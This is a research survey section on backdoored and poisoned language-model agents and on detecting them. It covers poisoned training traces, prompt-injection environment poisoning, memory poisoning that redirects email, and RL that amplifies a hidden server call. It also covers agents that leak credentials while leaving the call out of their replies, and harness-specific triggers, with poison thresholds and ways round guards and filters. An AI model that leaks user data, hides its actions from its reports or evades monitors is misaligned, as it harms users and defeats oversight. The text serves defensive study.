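The models in the table are from 2023 and 2024, and the agents built on them were not very capable. The backdoored database agent on GPT-3.5 Turbo completed about 40% of its tasks. GPT-4o, the newest model tested, missed 12% of attacks on the file agent and flagged 6% of harmless runs. This suggests that better models make better judges, although the evidence comes from only one task.

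The team did not test an attacker who knows how ReAgent works. They argue that keeping the payload out of the thoughts would expose it to the step check, while putting it into the thoughts would expose it to the comparison at the end. This assumes that the backdoored model judges both comparisons accurately, but an attacker who controls the training might train it to approve its own payload. A separate, clean model could do the judging instead, but ReAgent would then lose an advantage, since the defender would need more than the agent.

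### Detectors that ignore what the agent writes

A detector can also ignore the wording of a run and use features such as the order of the tool calls and the time between them. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, reduced each run to 51 numbers describing how many different tools the agent used, how often it repeated a sequence, how much data went in and out, and how long the steps took. Sanna then trained a classifier on labelled runs to separate backdoored runs from harmless ones.

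The data consisted of 1,198 runs, half of them backdoored, from agents built on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. When Sanna trained and tested a detector on the same model, the detector was right 92.7% of the time on average. On the other five models, its accuracy fell to 49.2%, about the same as guessing.

Timing was the main reason. For five of the ten timing measures, the standard deviation across models was at least 80% of the mean. None of the 15 measures of order and repetition varied that much. Some of the variation may have come from the servers rather than the models, because each model ran on different hardware.

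A single detector trained on runs from all six models reached 89.8%. Adding the model's identity as an input raised this only to 90.6%, so most of the improvement came from including every model in the training data. A company that added a seventh model would probably need new examples from it, including backdoored ones.

Even the 92.7% is probably optimistic. Sanna simulated the backdoors by putting malicious examples into the agent's context or giving it tools that secretly copied data, and did not change any model's weights. Each backdoored run also had to differ from the harmless average by more than one standard deviation on at least two measures, which excluded the runs that such a detector would find hardest. No attacker tried to imitate normal behaviour, and each model's test set contained only 40 runs.

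In Sanna's example, 100 of 10,000 daily runs are backdoored. The best version of the detector would catch 93 of them but also flag 703 harmless runs, so 88% of its alarms would be false.

In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied a detector that depends mostly on the order of events. In the attack, a planted document leads the agent to save a rule about where to send mail. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and sends an email to the attacker's address. If a logged memory call is the only way to get that address, the agent has to make the call before it sends the email. Leong found this order in all 289 successful attacks.

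Flagging every session in which the agent retrieved something from memory before sending mail gave an AUROC of 0.956. A classifier with 19 features reached 0.990 because the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of feature values. A lookup table that stored the usual label for each combination scored the same. When Leong tested the method on combinations missing from the training data, its accuracy dropped to 76.2%, the same as calling every session a successful attack.

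These scores also don't measure how the rule performs on ordinary work, because the comparison sessions were all failed attacks. An assistant that looks up a client's address and then writes to the client produces the same sequence as the attack. In tests with 13 models, the rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. A check on the recipient alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two checks combined still flagged 45%.

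The rule can also miss attacks. Some frameworks search the memory themselves and insert the result into the model's context, which leaves no tool call in the agent's log. In one test on GPT-4.1, the rule flagged all 39 attacks that used a logged memory call and none of the 57 in which the framework supplied the planted text. Leong points out that operators can close this gap by having the framework log its own searches. An attack split across several agents could leave a similar gap if one agent retrieved the address and another sent the email.

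An earlier version of the paper recommended running the rule as a first filter, before a check on the recipient, but Leong has withdrawn that advice. The current version also drops a result on newer models because it could not be reproduced from the released code and data.

The two detectors fail to generalise for opposite reasons. Sanna's timing measures help to identify backdoored runs on one model, but they change from model to model. Leong's sequence carries over much better. When Leong held out each of nine models in turn, a classifier trained on the other eight separated successful from failed attacks perfectly in six of the nine cases. The sequence carries over because it follows from how the agent accesses its memory, but harmless sessions access memory in the same way. Similarly, Sanna's measures of order were stable across models but could not identify backdoors on their own.

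A log of tool names and times shows that the agent retrieved something and later sent an email, but not whether the retrieved value was the address in the email or who put that value into the memory. A detector has to read the contents of the calls to determine either.

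## Web and customer-service agents poisoned through their supply chain

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested several guard models on agents that leak their users' data, and the guards caught very little. Guard models read the contents of an agent's messages and tool calls, which should give them an advantage over detectors that see only tool names and times. The researchers' explanation is that the guards judge inputs and outputs in isolation, while a leak is recognisable only from the rest of the run. The guards' training could also explain the results, because they had mostly learned to recognise harmful content, and a customer's address isn't harmful.

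The agents in the study were trained by a common method, in which a developer has a large "teacher" model carry out thousands of tasks and saves its trajectories, or traces. The developer then fine-tunes a smaller, cheaper "student" model to imitate those traces. The datasets can contain tens of thousands of steps, so a developer is unlikely to read them all.

### Three entry points

To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs the student to learn from steps in which the observation contains the trigger and the action is the payload. Boisvert and colleagues studied three ways to achieve this:

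1. The attacker supplies training traces and includes some poisoned steps.
2. The attacker publishes a base model that already has the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.
3. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses while collecting traces. It returns text with a prompt injection in it, the teacher obeys, and the developer saves the result as a demonstration.

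In environment poisoning, the paper's term for an attack through a page or tool, the attacker needs no access to the dataset. In the web experiment, the poisoned traces also had to pass an automatic filter, in which one model wrote a goal that would explain the teacher's recent steps and another scored how well the trace fitted that goal. Only high-scoring traces entered the dataset, yet 1,242 of its roughly 54,000 samples contained the attack.

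The teacher model can also contain the backdoor. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) studies a training method in which the student learns from the teacher's continuing feedback. The attacker distributes a seemingly normal teacher and needs no control over the student's training settings.

### Leaking data without failing the task

The team used two standard sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up accounts and change orders. In WebArena, it completes tasks on websites through a browser. Most of the student models were open models from 2024 with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

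Once triggered, the customer-service agent was meant to send the customer's details to the attacker's server, and the web agent was meant to send its user's goal. An attack counted as successful only if the data went to the attacker's address. In Yang and colleagues' terms, these are Observation-Attacks, because the triggers were in what the agents observed. The customer-service agent's trigger was in a τ-Bench tool result, and the web agent's was in a part of the WebArena page that the agent reads but a human visitor doesn't see.

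The agent could send the data and then finish its job. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters completed 22.6% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poisoned samples. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned and clean agents as equally good. Each figure comes from 345 runs, so the six-point gap could be chance. Even if the gap is real, a developer with no clean agent for comparison would see only the large improvement over the original model.

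A more disruptive payload was easier to notice. A backdoor meant to send the browser to the attacker's website worked in 69% of triggered runs, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

### How many poisoned samples it took

The retail dataset had about 4,000 samples and the web dataset about 45,000. The table shows the effect of adding poisoned traces directly to these datasets.

| Dataset | Poisoned samples | Share of the data | Attack success rate |
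|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench retail | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench retail | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench retail | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| τ-Bench retail | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

In τ-Bench, adding 20 poisoned samples took the backdoor from almost never working to almost always working. In WebArena, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. These thresholds probably depend on the model, the trigger and the details of training, so a developer can't assume that 80 poisoned samples are harmless.

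The attack succeeded more often on the larger student models than on the smallest. With 200 poisoned samples, it worked 47.0% of the time on the model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Size also affected how well the backdoor transferred to a new job. When planted with retail traces at the same 5% poisoning rate, it worked on 82.1% of airline tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

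The wording of the trigger mattered more than its length. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger in ordinary English worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but clearly reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks. This makes filters that look for strange text less useful, because attackers have the least reason to use the triggers that such filters would find most easily.

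### Further training on clean data

To test the second entry point, the team took agents whose training data had been poisoned, 50% of it in τ-Bench and 25% in WebArena, and trained them further on clean data. The τ-Bench agents were trained on up to 5,000 clean samples, of which 70 were airline tasks and the rest were general examples of tool use. The WebArena agents were trained on their original dataset without the poisoned samples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in τ-Bench and 100% of the time in WebArena.

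The backdoor was planted with so much poisoned data that it is hard to say whether one planted with 100 samples would last as long. The main clean training in τ-Bench was also light, with a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor and two passes through the data instead of five. A second test used the original learning rate but trained only a small set of added weights, and the attack success rate stayed at 100% there too.

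Later work suggests that backdoors often survive further training, but not always. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports four outcomes when a developer fine-tunes a backdoored agent: erasure, partial survival, persistence and what it calls rerouting. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in 0.1% of a model's pretraining text that survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, but only 10% of the time when the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task.

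Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, starting from the retail agent trained on 5% poisoned data. They trained it on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. After three passes, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

They point out that this kind of reward doesn't penalize a leak if the agent still completes the task. An even simpler obstacle in this experiment was that the trigger never appeared during the reinforcement learning, so the agent had no occasion to leak, and even a reward that penalized leaks would have had almost no effect. If the trigger does appear, a reward for finished tasks can strengthen a backdoor.

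### Is this just prompt injection?

Environment poisoning starts with a prompt injection, and the team used the same injected text as the trigger when testing the student. Because a clean model might also obey that text, they showed it to the student before fine-tuning as well and compared the results.

| Tasks | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
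| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 41% | 92% |

The injection alone explains a substantial part of the WebArena result, but fine-tuning on the poisoned traces added 83 percentage points in τ-Bench and 51 in WebArena. Fine-tuning lastingly changed the student model, which follows the injected text far more reliably than before.

Some of the increase may come from ordinary learning rather than poisoning. The WebArena student completed only 0.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning and 16.3% afterwards, and a model that can barely operate a browser may also be unable to carry out an attacker's instructions. A better comparison would be a student fine-tuned on clean traces from the same teacher. If that student followed the injected instructions 60% of the time, the poisoned traces would account for 32 of the 51 points.

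Testing the student on altered versions of the injected text would also help. If the student leaks data in response to any injection, it has become more susceptible to injections in general. If it leaks when it sees a fragment of the original text with the instructions removed, it has a backdoor in the strict sense. The directly poisoned traces already produced this kind of backdoor, since their triggers contained no instruction to send data.

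### Guard models as a filter on training data

A developer can run a guard model over the traces before training. The team tested four: IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and ServiceNow's AprielGuard. Most of the team worked at ServiceNow. Each cell shows the share of poisoned samples caught, then the share of harmless samples flagged.

| Guard model | Web, poisoned traces | Retail, poisoned traces | Web, poisoned environment | Retail, poisoned environment |
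|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |

In the retail data, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about half of the harmless samples because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. In the poisoned samples, it often flagged a customer's card number and missed the tool result that contained the injection. Those flags did not count as detections because the guard had to flag the right turn.

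AprielGuard's 69.3% is by far the best result, with no false alarms. The poisoned web pages contained explicit instructions to AI agents, and AprielGuard's training had included attacks of this kind. When the trigger was ordinary text with no instructions, AprielGuard caught only 3.19% of the poisoned web samples.

Even at the 69.3% detection rate, the filter would leave roughly 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples in the dataset (the paper gives 372). Boisvert and colleagues conclude that this is enough to implant a backdoor, since 225 samples had some effect in the earlier web experiment. They are probably right that the filter would not make the data safe, but the strength of the remaining backdoor is uncertain, because the web experiment's reported success rate was merely above zero at 225 samples and 99.1% at 454, and its samples used a different trigger.

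The retail data provides stronger evidence against filtering. The best detector, gpt-oss-safeguard, would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned samples, when 100 were enough for the attack to succeed 97.1% of the time. It would also remove about half of the harmless samples, raising the poisoned share of the dataset from 5% to nearly 8%.

### Guards at run time

The team also ran two guards while the agents worked. Granite Guardian checked for jailbreaks, harm and unethical behaviour, and LlamaFirewall, a set of filters from Meta, checked for prompt injections, insecure code and hidden characters. Either guard could stop a task as soon as it flagged an observation or an action.

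In the retail tasks, both the directly poisoned agent and the one from the poisoned environment leaked data in 100% of triggered runs, with or without a guard. The guards did slightly better in the web tasks. LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 93.9% for the directly poisoned agent, and from 91.7% to 84.6% for the agent from the poisoned environment. Granite Guardian reduced the rate to 95.2% for the directly poisoned agent and had no measurable benefit for the agent from the poisoned environment.

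### Watch the Weights

The last defence looks for traces of the backdoor inside the model rather than in the text. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from the idea that fine-tuning changes a model most in the directions that correspond to its new behaviours. The defender needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but no examples of the trigger.

1. For selected weight matrices in each layer, subtract the old weights from the new ones: ΔW = W_new − W_old.
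2. Split the change into separate directions by singular value decomposition, ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Here uᵢ is a direction in the layer's output and σᵢ is the size of the change along it. Keep the 20 directions with the largest σᵢ from each matrix.
3. Run the model on harmless inputs. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between uᵢ and the activations of any token. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree.
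4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges.

In the original tests, the backdoors made chat models comply with harmful requests. Watch the Weights flagged at least 93% of triggered responses in eight of nine set-ups and 67% in the other, with false-alarm rates below 1%.

On the agents, it flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so it could not usefully separate triggered tasks from harmless ones.

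Boisvert and colleagues blame the harmless data used to set the normal ranges. For τ-Bench, that data was 1,000 samples, mostly general examples of tool use, so genuine airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena, it was 10,000 traces from the same websites, collected for a different project.

The amount of data may also have been a problem. Suppose a new harmless input comes from the same source as the n − 1 inputs that set the ranges. All n are equally likely to have the highest similarity on a given direction, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

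2t / n.

The original settings give 40 directions per layer, or 1,120 for a 28-layer model such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. With 1,000 samples, the bound is 2.24, which guarantees nothing because probabilities can't exceed 1. With 10,000 samples, it is about 0.22. If the team kept those settings, the τ-Bench ranges could have been unreliable even with perfectly matched data, but mismatched data must explain most of the false alarms in WebArena. Agent runs are also often much longer than chats, and each extra token is another chance to leave the normal range.

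Better calibration might rescue the method. Its failure therefore gives little support to the idea that defences fail because they judge actions in isolation.

### Too little context or the wrong training?

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that defences need to examine the full interaction, including the user's goal. This is plausible for a leak like the office agent's, which can look almost identical to a legitimate message.

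*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) similarly notes that whether forwarding a document is a leak depends on whether the user knows the recipient, which the text of the step doesn't reveal. Its detector reads the whole run and checks each recipient against the user's contact list. On synthetic prompt-injection attacks, it caught 98.5% of compromised runs and flagged 1.5% of ordinary ones. But the detector was trained on thousands of labelled attacks, so these results don't show whether the extra context or the training mattered more.

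The guard results in *Malice in Agentland* are ambiguous in the same way. The filters that ran alongside the agents checked for injections, insecure code and several kinds of harm, but none checked specifically for data going to the wrong recipient. Showing such a guard the full run might only give it more harmless-looking text to approve.

AprielGuard's results suggest that training matters a great deal. It caught 69.3% of the samples in the poisoned web environment, while two of the other guards caught none. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports a similar gap on its developers' own set of attacks on agents: it caught 91%, and the other three guards caught between 1% and 21%. *StepGuard* (2026) also finds that guards for harmful content generally struggle with agents. Training on agent runs improved some guards' verdicts on whole trajectories, but didn't consistently improve those on single steps.

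*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested how well GPT-4.1 mini could find the point at which a coding agent turned harmful. The model caught 58% of the harmful runs when shown only the current step, 60% when also shown the three previous steps, 62% with the previous five, and 60% with all previous steps.

Changing the instructions made a bigger difference. When the judge was asked only whether the step was safe, it caught 52% of harmful runs and flagged 44.2% of harmless ones. A prompt with a list of violations and examples raised detection to 62% and lowered false alarms to 36.4%.

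This favours the training explanation, but not decisively. The violation in each harmful *StepShield* run is a specific step, so a judge often has enough evidence without the history. The comparison of window sizes also doesn't report how false alarms changed.

A cleaner experiment would vary both what the guard is trained to detect and how much of the run it sees, using the same set of leaking and harmless runs. Researchers would train two guards from the same base model, one on harmful content and one on data sent to recipients that the task doesn't require. Each guard would judge the runs twice, first from single steps and then from the full run with the user's request. Researchers would set the threshold in each case so that the guard stops the same share of harmless runs, for example 5%.

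| What the guard sees | Guard trained on harmful content | Guard trained on misdirected data |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Poor detection expected | Good detection if training was the problem |
| Full run and user's request | Good detection if isolation was the problem | Good detection expected under either explanation |

If only the guard with both the full run and the new training did well, each explanation would be partly right. A version of the test without retraining could use gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts a written policy, and change that policy instead. Boisvert and colleagues tried something similar by prompting GPT-5 to look for attempts to extract data from the web agent, but they report no score for that judge.

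The choice of harmless runs would matter as much as the choice of guards. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared detectors with and without access to earlier steps, and their ranking reversed when the researchers removed message length as a clue. An outgoing call could reveal an attack in a similar way. In *Malice in Agentland*, the researchers themselves gave the web agent the ability to call outside addresses, so the original harmless traces probably contain no such calls. A rule that blocked every call to an unapproved address could then have stopped the leak based on a single action. A test can show whether a guard needs the rest of the run only if the harmless set includes agents that send similar data to outside recipients for good reasons.

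## A hidden tool call that ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens

When Boisvert and colleagues rewarded their backdoored agent for completing clean tasks, it kept leaking data about as often as before. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of training can strengthen a backdoor. They trained two models to consult an outside server on rare occasions, then ran reinforcement learning with untampered tasks and rewards. The server gave correct answers, so the models earned more reward when they used it, and they came to use it almost all the time.

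### A server that knows the answers

The attacker in this study adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data and keeps a server online. In each poisoned example, the model sends the user's question to the server and uses the reply in its answer. Every call gives the attacker a copy of the question, which exposes the developer's tasks during training and what users ask after release.

Lai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. After fine-tuning, the models consulted the server in at most 0.2% of their responses. The reinforcement learning tasks were exam questions, maths problems and database queries from public datasets. The prompts didn't mention any tools, but the training environment ran a command if the model wrote one.

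The server was probably better than a real attacker's would be. It held the published answers to every training and test question because the team wanted to isolate the effect of the reward. A real attacker would have to guess which datasets the developer uses. The developer would also have to allow internet access during training. This does happen, and Lai and colleagues cite Alibaba's ROME agent, which opened an unauthorised outside connection during its own reinforcement learning.

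### Why the call earns more reward

The team trained the models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each task, the model writes a group of G answers and a program gives each one a reward r. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Some versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

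Suppose the model writes four answers to an exam question, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One answer uses the server and is right. The model works out the other three by itself and gets one right. The average reward is 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5.

In this group, the call did no better than the model's own correct answer, but over many groups it does better on average than unaided answers because the server is always right. In one run, Qwen3-8B started with 44% accuracy on the training tasks. If one answer in each group of four uses the server, the expected average reward is (1 + 3 × 0.44) / 4 = 0.58. The call then has an average advantage of +0.42, compared with −0.14 for an unaided answer.

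A simplified model also explains the timing. Let x be the share of answers that use the server, q the accuracy of those answers and p the accuracy of unaided ones. If the model's only choice is whether to call the server, the average push towards calling is proportional to

x(1 − x)(q − p).

This push is about 125 times weaker at x = 0.2% than at x = 50%, so a rare behavior can stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

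Qwen3-8B followed roughly this pattern. Lai and colleagues report a call rate of exactly 0% for the first 144 training steps and nearly 100% by step 300. They also report that calls had a higher advantage than other answers from around step 80. This is possible only if the model had made some calls by then, so the 0% is probably rounded or smoothed.

In the run that started at 44% accuracy, the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%, and accuracy also rose to 97%. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going very well.

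### How far the habit spread

The team tested one backdoor that could activate on any question and another triggered by a standard instruction from multiple-choice tests. The instruction had to be common in the reinforcement learning data, because the reward could strengthen the tool call only on questions where the model sometimes made it.

| Model | Backdoor | Server calls after reinforcement learning |
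|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Any question | Nearly 100% of training inputs, about 20% of new ones |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Any question | About 98% of training inputs, about 13% of new ones |
| Qwen3-8B | Triggered | About 30% of new inputs with the trigger, 0% without |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Triggered | About 73% of inputs with the trigger, 7% without |

The paper's headline ranges are 40% to 98% for training inputs and 13% to 30% for new inputs. The 40% seems to come from three repeat runs on Haiku, which reached between 40% and 65%. The range for new inputs leaves out Haiku's 73%, though it is unclear whether the 73% refers to training inputs or new ones.

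The rates on new inputs can go higher. When the team expanded the training tasks from five datasets to seven, the hidden tool call carried over to unfamiliar questions more often. Developers usually want varied training data because it also helps useful skills carry over.

The trigger hid the backdoor better in Qwen than in Haiku. Haiku made the hidden tool call on 7% of prompts without the trigger, so a tester who ran 50 ordinary prompts and looked at the tool calls would have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. The same test on Qwen would probably find nothing.

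Reinforcement learning did not always strengthen the habit. Another Qwen checkpoint, fine-tuned with a poison rate of 2%, showed no amplification after the same 600 steps. The formula suggests that this is because x was so close to zero that the model almost never made the call, so there was nothing to reward. But 2% is not a safe limit. Elsewhere, Lai and colleagues report that the poisoned share in their experiments was below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with a 2% run being too weak. The triggered backdoor also needed far fewer examples, 30 for Qwen and nine for Haiku.

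### When the planted action earns nothing

Clean reinforcement learning has left other backdoors almost unchanged. In *Kerkoporta*, the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% on a 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to 83.8% on a 9-billion-parameter model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the rate for the file-path trigger rose by only 0.7 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training. A prompt counted as a success there if the payload appeared in any of 32 attempts.

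The difference is whether the planted action raises the reward. In these studies, as in the one by Boisvert and colleagues, the action earned no extra reward, so q equals p and the push is zero. The clean tasks also lacked the trigger. By contrast, the server call in Lai and colleagues' study occurred during training and improved the score.

A developer could make q smaller than p by penalising every outside request that a task doesn't need. Training should then suppress the call, as long as the trigger appears during training.

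### What the server can teach

An attacker can also use the server to change the model's answers when it makes no call. Lai and colleagues had the server add a product recommendation to its correct answer, along with an instruction for the model to copy the recommendation. GRPO trains the model on its own answer, including anything it copied, but not on the server's text itself. The reward for the correct answer therefore also reinforced the recommendation.

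On 103 new questions about which 3D printer to buy, the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that mentioned the planted brand rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of the model's previous favourite fell from 64% to 21%.

A more harmful version replaced the recommendation with code that contained a security flaw. The team gave Qwen3-8B 300 new coding tasks and counted only the responses in which it did not contact the server. The share of these responses with the flaw rose from 6% to 72%. In a control run without poisoned fine-tuning data, the share stayed at 2%, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the increase. The effect was smaller on Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, where the share rose from 12% to at most 22%.

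Claude Haiku 4.5 still sent users' questions to the server, but it refused to copy the advertisement, which it described as an attempt to make it promote a product. The reported tests of insecure code cover Qwen and Nemotron, so they don't show whether Haiku would have refused insecure code too.

The copied flaw is harder to detect than the tool call. A monitor that checks every outgoing request would miss insecure code that the model writes without calling the server. The flaw is easiest to detect during training, when the server's text first appears in the transcripts.

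### What the transcript audit found

The team ran two automated checks on a 1% sample of the responses from Haiku's training. The first was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that detects harmful content. It flagged 13 of 409 responses, none of which contained the planted call. The second was a general auditor, a Claude Haiku model with a prompt that the team refined over several attempts. With the best prompt, it flagged 22 responses, one of them correctly.

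We can't conclude much from these numbers. One of the 22 flags was correct (4.5%), but with so few flags, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 23%. The team also doesn't report how many of the 409 responses contained the call, so we don't know what share of them the auditor missed.

The sample may have contained very few hidden calls. If half of its responses had contained the call, an auditor that picked 22 at random would have been right about 11 times. The main Haiku run lasted 313 steps and is listed at 512 responses per step, so 409 responses would be 1% of the total from about 80 steps. The sample may therefore come from an early stretch in which calls were still uncommon.

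The other possibility is that the auditor saw many calls and accepted them. That would be surprising, because it was prompted to flag requests to outside addresses that were not part of the task. Lai and colleagues still expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch these.

They are probably right. The tasks offered no tools, so any outside request was unusual. A count of these requests would have risen from almost none to nearly one per response, and nobody would have had to judge whether a particular response was harmful.

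### When the server's replies steer the conversation

A server can also use its replies to obtain more data after the model is in use. The backdoored agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* were assistants for livestreamers, students and people caring for patients with Alzheimer's disease. Their triggers were combinations of ordinary terms from each field. A leak can then continue over several turns:

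1. The user asks a question that contains the trigger terms. The agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it out in what looks like a search request.
2. The server compares the data with a list of details it wants, such as a name or location.
3. Its reply contains useful information, along with a hint about something missing. For example, it might mention that connection quality depends on the user's region.
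4. The agent asks the user about this. The answer becomes part of what it can leak on the next turn.

The reply also repeats the trigger terms, which keeps the backdoor active even if the user's next message doesn't contain them.

In tests on three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, a backdoor with a trigger of two or more terms activated on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general questions. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the backdoor would activate for its intended victims, who use those terms in their everyday work.

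The server's reply had to pass a reranker, which keeps only the most relevant search results, and then one of two filters for suspicious text. The table shows how often each kind of reply reached the agent.

| Server's reply | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| With an open request for personal details | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| With an indirect hint | 86.7% | 81.2% |

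The filters stopped open requests reasonably well, but they checked incoming text, and the user's data was in the outgoing request. Even a filter that blocked every hint would have acted after the first leak.

The multi-turn figures are estimates rather than measurements of real conversations. They were calculated by multiplying the trigger's success rate by the share of replies that get through, and assuming that each successful turn reveals two of ten personal details. A fully cooperative user would lose about 7.8 details in five turns. If the user continues or keeps the trigger active only half the time, the estimate falls to 2.6. The formula printed with these figures doesn't reproduce them. For the fully cooperative user, it gives 5.2 or 6.1, depending on the filter. Longer conversations plausibly leak more, but the exact amounts are unreliable.

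A trajectory-level detector could look for an agent that reads its memory and then contacts an outside address. The experimenters counted an attack as successful when the agent did this with the attacker's address. A defender doesn't know that address, and without it the detector would flag many assistants that have no backdoor, as Leong's rule did.

### An extra call that the reply leaves out

Users often judge an agent by its own summary of what it did, and a backdoor can make that summary incomplete. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that behaved normally until the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, it did what the user asked but also made a tool call that sent the user's credentials to an attacker, and its reply described only the requested work.

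Here the attacker also controlled the reinforcement learning and designed its reward to favour secrecy. After this training, the agent made the extra call in 99.6% of triggered runs, compared with 98.1% after fine-tuning alone. It made the call in less than 1% of runs without the trigger and mentioned it in only 0.16% of triggered replies.

In *SilentCall*, the same team later found that the special reward was unnecessary (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the experiment with 1,000 test conversations per condition. At the model's least random setting, fine-tuning alone produced the extra call in at least 99.6% of triggered runs, and no reply mentioned it. Reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. The model had learned from replies copied from clean conversations, which didn't mention an extra call. When the researchers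 showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the call in more than 90% of its replies.

The follow-up, *SilentCall*, also undermined a proposed warning sign. The *Sleeper Cell* agent scored 0.57 on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, compared with 0.81 for the original model, and the team had suggested that such a drop might reveal tampering. *SilentCall* added a control model fine-tuned only on clean data. For the larger of the two models, the clean and backdoored versions scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other, so fine-tuning itself had caused the drop.

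Monitoring the calls worked better. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier checks each call in isolation and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model that reads the conversation. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of harmless ones. Adding the language model cut that to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every malicious call. In this test, a single call was enough to detect the attack, and the conversation helped mainly to clear harmless calls.

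All the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence of how well the monitor would detect other attacks. The false-alarm rate is per call, so if errors were independent, the monitor would raise at least one false alarm in 16% of harmless ten-call runs.

The coding agents in *Kerkoporta* also hide a triggered call among legitimate ones, but the trigger can arrive in a tool result during the task. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the agents worse at ordinary coding, which might have deterred buyers. A short round of clean reinforcement learning repaired much of the damage to the smaller model. Its score on one set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after the poisoning, then rose to 35.6% after the clean training. The larger model recovered less. On a test of real software bugs, its score dropped from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there,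 although much of the loss came from tasks that ran out of time.

These agents acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before they made the call. When the researchers left this acknowledgement out of the training data, the attack success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore look for the acknowledgement. The researchers warn that this may stop working, because others have already trained backdoored models whose reasoning looks harmless.

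The attacker can also tie the backdoor to one harness. In one version, the backdoor activated only if the harness offered a particular tool. With the tool, the attack worked in 62.8% of triggered runs on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. Without the tool, or in a different harness, it never worked, even with the trigger. A buyer who tested the model in one harness and deployed it in another could miss the backdoor even if they used the right trigger in testing.

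## An attack split across several agents

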